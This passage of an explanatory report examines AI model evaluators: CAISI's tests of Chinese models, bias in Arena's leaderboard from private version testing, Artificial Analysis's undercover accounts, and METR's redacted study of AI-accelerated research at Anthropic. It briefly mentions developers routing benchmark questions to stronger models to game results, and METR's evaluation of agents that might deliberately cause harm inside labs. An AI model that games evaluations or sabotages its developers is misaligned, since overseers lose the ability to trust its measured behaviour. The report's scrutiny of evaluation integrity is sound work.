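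CAISI has since concentrated on cybersecurity. Later in July it tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

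The newest evaluation of a Chinese model on NIST's list covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), CAISI published the evaluation on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. NIST now calls the centre CAISSI.

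### Was the gap larger on the private tests?

DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. On six of the seven public tests in the same evaluation, the gap was 7 points or less. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of those six public tests, but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2.

The gap was large on some public tests as well as on the private ones. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the other public test, DeepSeek was 39 points behind GPT-5.5, the largest gap of all. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of those puzzles and estimated the rest of the score, but GLM-5.2 was also far behind, by 31 points. In the 2025 results, DeepSeek V3.1 trailed by more than 30 points on Cybench, which is also public.

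Contamination is one possible explanation, but Qin and colleagues found mixed evidence of it in DeepSeek's models. A later DeepSeek model did worse on altered programming tasks. However, the company's base model reproduced none of the GPQA questions the researchers checked, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain DeepSeek V4's score on that test.

American models have also been exposed to public benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Contamination would make the gap wider on private tests than on public ones only if it had raised the Chinese models' public scores more.

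GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, is a particular problem for this explanation because it scores almost the same as DeepSeek V4 throughout the table. It trails GPT-5.5 by 37 points on PortBench but only 8 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI may have overfitted it too, but it seems more likely that PortBench requires something that cheaper models lack, wherever they come from.

**The choice of tests** could produce the same pattern without any contamination. The private tests in the table are hard, and most of the public ones are nearly saturated, which limits how far apart the scores can be. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 scores 96% and DeepSeek 90%, so even a perfect score would put GPT-5.5 only 10 points ahead. Comparing the odds of a correct answer is fairer. GPT-5.5 gets 24 questions right for every one it gets wrong, while DeepSeek gets nine right, so GPT-5.5's odds are 2.7 times as good. They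 are 4.5 times as good on PortBench but only 1.5 times as good on SWE-bench Verified. Saturation therefore explains part of the contrast, but GPT-5.5's lead still differs between these two software tests. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified may hide some of the real difference.

CAISI could separate the effect of secret questions from the effect of harder ones by writing a private test matched to GPQA in difficulty and checking whether Chinese models' scores drop more from GPQA to the private test than American models' scores do.

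The set-up can also affect the scores. CAISI ran every model on PortBench in the same simple scaffold, with a fixed token budget. Even an effect as large as the 15 points that Epoch AI found for an earlier Kimi model would shrink the gap on PortBench but not close it. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score before it started. This rules out a badly broken installation, but it doesn't show that the scaffold suits DeepSeek, because GPQA needs no scaffold.

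Smaller choices also affected the scores. Mathematics scores in the July report were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so CAISI used the prompt. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in that report and 24% in the joint assessment with the UK the same month, a gap well above the standard error of 0.9 points. CAISI also tested the American models with some of their safety filters switched off, so the scores measure what those models can do, which in cybersecurity is more than most customers can get them to do.

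PortBench has one weakness that could favour the American models. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never received the tasks. It accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which did receive them. Nothing suggests that either company trained on PortBench, but any leak from these runs would have come through those services.

### From scores to months behind

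CAISI's best-known finding about DeepSeek V4 was that it lagged the frontier by about eight months. By DeepSeek's own results, the model matched others that were only about two months old. The difference comes largely from which tests each used and how CAISI combined the results.

CAISI gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))). It then fits these values to the results of 35 models. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI also estimates when American models reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released eight months before DeepSeek V4.

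The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. DeepSeek V4 beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but loses badly on ARC-AGI-2, so its overall position depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the table, seems to have counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without ARC-AGI-2 and put it level with a model released six months earlier. Some of the narrowing from eight months to six may come from the change in tests rather than from Chinese progress.

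### A government with an interest in the ranking

NIST had little reason to care which company had the best face recognition software, and Chinese companies have at times led its rankings. CAISI has more reason to care which country's models do best. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and assess international competition, and it is also the American AI industry's main point of contact in the government. When it published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

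A sceptic could say that the US government found American models to be the best on tests that only it can run. CAISI could tilt such a ranking without falsifying anything. Its staff could check harder for faults in a test when an American model did badly than when a Chinese one did, and nobody outside CAISI would notice.

CAISI's presentation of its results gives the sceptic some support. CAISI said it had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard, but outsiders can confirm this only if the list was published beforehand. One chart compared the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report with those from CAISI's set on which DeepSeek lagged. The full table was on the same page, but the chart made the contrast look starker. PortBench also falls short of the public design that Truong and colleagues recommend. CAISI promised a detailed description in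 May, but its July report still described the test in a few lines, without the number of tasks or an example.

Several facts weigh against the sceptic's view. CAISI didn't write ARC-AGI-2, and the gap on it was about as large as on PortBench. Anyone can rerun the public cybersecurity tests, which also show large gaps. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and none of the 31 public attacks it tried hijacked an agent running on GLM-5.2.

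UK AISI reached a similar estimate for cybersecurity, putting GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. Both institutes judged the model about as good as Opus 4.6 on at least some cybersecurity tasks. Their agreement gives the findings some support, although Britain is a close American ally and the two institutes work together.

National interest doesn't always favour low scores for Chinese models either. In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) credited Chinese open-weight models with "near-frontier performance" and used this to argue for an American alternative and tighter rules. An official who wants to boast about American AI would like Chinese models to do badly, but one who wants Congress to act may prefer them to do well, and CAISI's reports have included evidence that either could use.

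An evaluator in a country with less at stake could settle much of the argument. It can already download DeepSeek's weights and pay for access to GPT-5.5, so it would need only the PortBench tasks and an agreement to keep them secret. If it found the same gap, CAISI's critics could no longer attribute the gap to national bias.

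## Arena and Artificial Analysis: evaluators that sell services to the developers they rank

Arena and Artificial Analysis have a commercial interest in their results because both sell services to the developers they rank. Arena ranks models by asking the public to choose between their answers, while Artificial Analysis combines benchmark scores into a single index.

### How votes become a rating

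Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. They later renamed it LMArena, and it is now called Arena. A visitor types any request, and Arena shows answers from two models it has chosen, without naming them. The visitor then picks the better answer or declares a tie.

Arena rates AI models using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports, because simply counting wins would favor models that faced weaker opponents. Each AI model *i* has a strength *π*ᵢ, and its chance of beating model *j* is *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into ratings. As on CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning.

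Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a lead of about 70 points, so A should be about 141 points ahead of C and beat it 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. This inference assumes that the models' relative strengths stay the same whatever people ask. It can fail if A and B were compared mostly on coding questions, and B and C mostly on poetry.

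### 27 private versions from Meta

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large developers. They analysed about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena and had already asked why the site showed one of them so rarely. The paper discloses this.

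Arena lets developers test unreleased models anonymously and sends them the results privately. A developer can therefore test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and tried to identify the anonymous models' developers from the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 models from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The start-up Reka had one, and academic groups had none. These counts are estimates because the models' answers are sometimes wrong.

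Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, had indeed announced that it worked with developers on "preview testing". But Arena also promised that its next policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions, so the earlier policy probably hadn't made this clear.

Arena also denied favouring large developers, saying that anyone could submit as many versions as the site had room for and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four from Cohere on the main ranking, all submitted for their own experiments.

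The study doesn't show that Arena turned any developer away. But a small lab that doesn't know it can test several versions won't ask to, so a rule that applied to everyone could still have helped large developers most. Google DeepMind also disputed some of the study's numbers, according to Particle News' *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns*.

### How much luck adds to the best of ten

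A developer that tests many versions may find one that is really better, or it may pick the one that was luckiest with its voters, so the published score can rise through luck alone.

Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true rating of 1,300, and each measured rating is off by a normally distributed random error with standard deviation *s*. The developer sees all ten ratings and publishes the highest. On average, the published rating will be 1.54*s* above the true rating, or about 1,315 if *s* is 10 points.

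| Versions tested | Average gain from luck | Gain if *s* = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00*s* | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 22 |

An error of 10 rating points is realistic. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, each extra percentage point of wins adds about 7 rating points. After 1,200 votes, the win rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, or 10 rating points. After 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to about 6 rating points.

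Singh and colleagues gave much larger estimates. A summary in their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. Arena's own simulation, with 50 identical versions and 3,000 votes, produced a gain of about 11 points. The table supports Arena's result, since 2.25 times an error of 6.3 is about 14. Luck alone would add 50 points to the best of 20 versions only if each had fewer than 200 votes.

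The larger estimates make sense only if the versions really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, argues that such differences aren't a problem because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. If the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 10, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 34 points above the average version, and on average four-fifths of that gap reflects a real difference rather than measurement error.

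A real gain can still be unfair to a developer that tested only one version. The winning version may also be better mainly at pleasing Arena's visitors.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the margins of error overlapped, and with margins that wide, identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of just over two standard errors, so some of the gap probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

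The table also assumes that each version's luck is independent. On an ordinary benchmark, all versions answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports a typical correlation of 0.46 in one family of closely related models, which would reduce the 15 points to about 11. On Arena, different visitors judge each version on different requests, so the assumption is more reasonable.

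Even without private testing, many small leads don't show that one model is better than another. Yang and Chen checked 394 comparisons between adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on fixed benchmarks, and found that only three of the leads were statistically significant.

**A fresh measurement after release** can remove the bias, because errors in the new votes played no part in the developer's choice of version. This works only if Arena tests the same model, publishes the result whatever it is, and leaves out the earlier votes. If Arena combines 1,200 earlier votes with 2,000 new ones, a 15-point bias falls only to about 6 points. Further votes keep shrinking it, as Arena says, but by then the developer may have advertised the higher score for weeks.

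### Who receives the visitors' questions

Arena also showed some models much more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve the site for visitors. Uneven sampling needn't bias the ratings, because Arena can reweight the votes, but models with more votes get more precise ratings.

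Arena gives some developers more data than others. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every request that Arena sends to the model. Singh and colleagues estimated from each developer's share of comparisons that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data, Google 19.2%, and fully open-source models only 8.9%.

Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons and that the study had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues put models that have public weights but aren't fully open-source in a separate category, with 29.7% of the data. Together, the two categories make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

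Old requests to Arena can help a developer prepare for new ones, because some recur. About 7% of requests from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. Arena's visitors also have particular interests. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

To measure how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They compared the versions' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, a relative gain of up to 112%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the versions trained on Arena data did slightly worse.

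Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a static test with no human votes, so the experiment didn't measure a gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results correlate 98.6% with Arena's rankings, but this may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's data. They could have settled the question by submitting all three versions to Arena. Still, their experiment shows that training on Arena's data can make a model much better at Arena-style requests without improving its general knowledge.

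The team also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. If visitors' questions change, the ratings of these models reflect an older mix of questions. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking. Arena had retired or stopped showing 88% of models with public weights and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The difference is fairly small and could partly reflect the models' age or quality.

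### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three. They also asked it to sample models more fairly, treat open and proprietary models equally when retiring them, and list all retired models. Arena now publishes that list, and since July 2025 it has kept a public log of changes to its method.

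Arena still allows private testing without a fixed limit. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test ends. They can't stop the test of a public model or prevent Arena from publishing the score.

Arena introduced a warning label for scores from private tests. Previously, under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, it called a score "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and only until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena now marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes". The new rule covers more models, but the policy no longer gives a number of votes, and it doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count.

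Arena also now lists models with as few as 1,000 votes, whereas it used to wait for 3,000 unless the margin of error was already small. Scores based on fewer votes are noisier, so developers gain more by choosing the best of several versions.

Arena now explains less about how it samples models. In April 2026, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still mentioned that new and leading models might appear more often. The current policy mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

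### What developers buy from Arena

Arena became a company in April 2025 and launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations, that September. Developers and other businesses pay for detailed analyses of how Arena's visitors judge a model. TBPN Digest (2026) mentions separate results for mathematics, coding, following instructions and long conversations. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* reports that the company named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the users of its evaluations.

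The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so a large one could cut its spending at short notice.

Investors have put about $450 million into Arena. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists a first round of $100 million in May 2025. LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million in January, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Arena raised $200 million more in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). The University of California, where the project began, is among the investors.

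Arena's main argument for its independence is that selling a high rank would ruin the company. In TBPN Digest's summary, this holds even for a nine-figure payment, because customers pay for a ranking that people trust. The argument is convincing for an outright sale, which would probably become public eventually, but less convincing for small favours that outsiders would never notice.

The voting gives better protection because visitors don't know which models they are judging, and Arena counts only votes cast without that knowledge. Arena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the calculations, but they can't see the private versions that a developer tested and dropped.

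A paying developer could also rise in the ranking even if everyone at Arena acts honestly. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* reports that Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests and that its commercial service is built on the same system as the public ranking. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. If paying customers can test more versions or learn more from each test, they can better tune their models to the preferences of Arena's visitors. Votes cast after release would then confirm the higher rating, because visitors really would prefer the new model.

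Arena's policy doesn't mention its paid services, so readers can't tell whether customers get more tests or data than other developers. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced the revenue figure in *$100M in eight months*. He wrote that Arena works with developers "transparently and openly", but he didn't break the revenue down by customer.

### Artificial Analysis and its undercover accounts

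Artificial Analysis relies on benchmarks instead of public votes. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started it as a side project in 2023. In an interview for Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), Hill-Smith said they ran benchmarks themselves because developers all prompted their models differently. Google, he said, had written 32 worked examples for each MMLU topic to get a score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra that beat GPT-4's.

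Developers sometimes offer Artificial Analysis a private connection for testing. As with Reflection 70B's private API, this raises doubt about which model is answering. Artificial Analysis therefore also opens accounts that developers can't trace to it and runs its benchmarks and speed tests through them. It tells developers about this "mystery shopper" policy, and Hill-Smith said none had objected.

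If a model scores much better through the private connection than through an ordinary account, something is wrong. Small differences are harder to detect, since Artificial Analysis aims for a 95% margin of error of about one point on its index. A developer could also recognise questions from a well-known benchmark and route them to a better model, whichever account they come from. The check can't be used before release because ordinary accounts don't yet have access to the model.

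Private questions help with the second problem, and Artificial Analysis increasingly uses them. Its Intelligence Index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Version 5.0.1 combines nine tests, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company built two of them, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, and each makes up 15% of the index. Another 5% comes from a private set of 657 tasks in AutomationBench, a test by the software company Zapier. At least 35% of the index therefore comes from tests that Artificial Analysis built or that outsiders can't fully read.

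AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects. The model being tested works through files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, then produces the required documents. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check these documents against a list of requirements and compare the quality of the analysis and presentation with that of other models' work.

Using judge models from three companies makes it harder for any one company's model to decide the ranking. But the judges may still give higher scores to work that resembles their own, and other developers have no model on the panel. Artificial Analysis publishes the names of the judges, many of its prompts and a sample dataset, so outsiders can assess much of the design without seeing all the tasks.

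### An index that keeps changing

When Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index, a model's score can change even though the model hasn't. Suppose an index averages two tests, and a model scores 80% on the easy one and 40% on the hard one, giving it an index score of 60. If the evaluator replaces the easy test with one on which the model scores 30%, its index score falls to 35.

Reweighting the same scores can change which model leads. Suppose model A scores 60 in coding and 50 in science, while model B scores 50 and 58. With equal weights, A leads 55 to 54. If science counts for 60% instead, B leads 54.8 to 54.

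Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index several times in 2026. Version 4.0 replaced three benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 led with 51 points, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. In June, the company upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights. In August, when Claude Opus 5 led with 63, the company switched to new grading models, which raised scores slightly. Because of these changes, the 12-point difference between the two leaders isn't all progress. Version 4.2 followed in September, and version 5 soon after.

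There are good reasons for these changes: old tests become saturated, and Hill-Smith argued that building new tests is the only defence against developers training for a particular one. But comparing results over time requires models that the evaluator has tested on both versions of the index. Even these give only a rough conversion, because a model that is good at coding may gain from a change that hurts another model. Publishing new results under both the old and new weights, at least for a while, would show how much of a change in the ranking came from the models.

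### What developers buy from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis has two main groups of customers. Businesses subscribe to reports that help them choose AI products and decide, for example, whether to rent chips or pay a company to host a model. AI companies pay for private tests of their own products. Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website", and Cameron described private testing as separate from the public rankings.

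These sales help pay for reruns, which have become very expensive on the newest models, but the sales also create the conflict of interest that worried Truong and colleagues. Artificial Analysis also decides how much each test counts, so an employee who wanted to help a customer could propose a new test or a different weight without altering any test result.

Artificial Analysis is much smaller than Arena, with just over 20 staff in early 2026. Its description of its business doesn't include a revenue figure. *Artificial Analysis*, a page on the jobs site Simplify, lists $250,000 in seed funding, but that figure may be incomplete.

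Artificial Analysis lists its backers on its website. They include Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined Meta in 2025, and Adam D'Angelo, who has served on OpenAI's board. The website also lists developers that cite the company's results, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, but the list doesn't show which are customers.

### Has payment changed a ranking?

There is no public evidence so far that a payment has changed a model's position in either ranking, so critics can point only to the incentive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* can't provide such evidence, because its data end in April 2025, five months before Arena launched its paid service. But it suggests that large developers could gain an advantage on Arena without paying for it.

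Competition between customers makes outright favouritism risky. Hill-Smith said developers accept the undercover accounts because each wants to be sure its competitors can't manipulate the results. A developer that saw a rival rise in the rankings for no obvious reason would probably complain.

Competition is a much weaker safeguard against rules that suit all the large customers, such as one that lets them test many versions and keep poor results private. Arena kept that rule after the study, although it had defended private testing before it had any paying customers.

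If Arena published when each developer became a customer and what it bought, researchers could look for signs that paying Arena affects a developer's rank. They could compare how the rank changed after the purchase with how it changed on tests by evaluators the developer hadn't paid. A rise on Arena alone would be suspicious but wouldn't prove favouritism, since a developer that buys detailed feedback from Arena's visitors should get better at pleasing them. It would be easier for Arena to publish how many private versions a developer had tested before each release, so that readers could estimate how much of a launch-day score might be luck.

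## METR at Anthropic: deep access without payment

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It charges developers nothing, unlike Arena and Artificial Analysis, which earn money from the developers they rank. But METR needs developers' cooperation, because much of what it studies happens inside the companies. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to its internal data, then removed most of the best evidence from the published report.

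### Who funds METR, and what developers give it

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it has built tests of what agents can do on a computer, from making small code edits to doing AI research. It now also reviews developers' safety claims.

Donations pay for nearly all of this work. METR lists charitable foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. It also gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

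METR takes no money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It does accept what it calls a significant amount of free tokens for using developers' models. Because it uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, they are a kind of payment. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy many tokens if a developer stopped supplying them, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased models or training records.

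METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in the reports they affect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding meets the financial condition fairly well. The operational condition is harder to meet, because METR can't study a company's internal research unless the company gives it access.

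Some details of METR's ties to developers may also be confidential. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to restricted even among its own staff. The system covers funding, relationships with developers, and access to models.

### A private report for each company

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR examined the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide what non-public evidence from them METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report.

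A company could also leave the exercise without METR telling the public. This creates much the same problem as Arena's private tests. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had dropped out, readers would have seen a report on four companies and had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

METR admitted that its interest in good relations with the companies had influenced some of its judgement calls. This is a useful warning, but readers can't correct for the effect unless they know which judgements it influenced and by how much.

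### Eleven weeks of data and interviews

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October the company announced that it had started with METR and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

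By then METR was two months into a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next, progress could keep getting faster, and safety researchers would have less time to study each model before its successor arrived.

The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI within the company. Anthropic did not pay METR, but supplied free tokens that METR used mostly to analyse the data.

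*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a fuller list from METR. Anthropic shared measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power it used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, whereas in Epoch AI's reruns and CAISI's tests of Chinese models, the evaluators ran the tests themselves. METR chose the method and drew the conclusions, but it had to work with scores that Anthropic gave it. A mistake in how Anthropic ran a benchmark could therefore have carried over into METR's results.

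### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR wrote that it wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

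The main evidence that METR could publish came from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, much as CAISI's scale does. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on which models METR includes and how difficult it assumes the tasks are. Suppose a developer's best model solves 20 of 100 tasks at the start of a year, 40 at the end and 80 a year later. If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, progress was twice as fast in the second year. But if tasks 41 to 80 are only half as far apart in difficulty as the earlier ones, progress was equally fast in both years.

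When METR varied this assumption, its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 the acceleration would hardly be noticeable. The AECI scores are therefore reasonable evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence of how much.

Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger. For example, if its models had gained 10 points a year and then 19, the ratio would be 1.9. If a more typical earlier figure were 13, a fairer ratio would be about 1.5. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the ratio was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

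METR also asked what Anthropic's staff had noticed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

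Even if the staff were right, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work of building a model 12 times faster and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for a training run, unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. Speeding up the 55% further would barely help, because the unchanged work now takes up nearly all the remaining time.

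METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. If the pace had doubled, the other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the figure.

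### What reruns would have missed

An outside evaluator can rerun public benchmarks only on models it can use. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The newest internal models make that argument much harder to defend. They also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9.

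Release dates can also mislead, because a company may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, or never release it. Brinsa therefore thinks one of the most useful facts METR had was the date when most Anthropic employees could first use a model. That date puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline, and rerunning a benchmark can't reveal it.

If Anthropic had let Epoch AI rerun every benchmark on every internal model, Epoch AI could have measured more precisely how fast the scores were rising and caught any errors in Anthropic's own runs. It still couldn't have determined from the scores why they were rising. AI assistance, extra staff and more computing power can all produce a better model, and an evaluator needs the company's internal records to tell these causes apart.

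### Two versions of the August report

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

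Using the private figures, METR put the speed-up at 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling the speed-up roughly two rather than less than two.

Anthropic could defend the public wording, since its best estimate was below two. But the wording left out the most important information for anyone worried about acceleration, that Anthropic thought it might already have passed that point, and a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.5.

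In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought these models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for this kind of risk.

This comparison is probably the best argument for deep access of anything METR found, because only someone with both versions could have made it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but it let METR publish a finding that made Anthropic's own report look less than candid.

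### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily on the main assessment. The approach to risk assessment that METR published in October 2026 allows METR to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with such a notice. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

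METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which might stop research from speeding up further. That analysis would have helped readers judge whether the current pace is likely to last.

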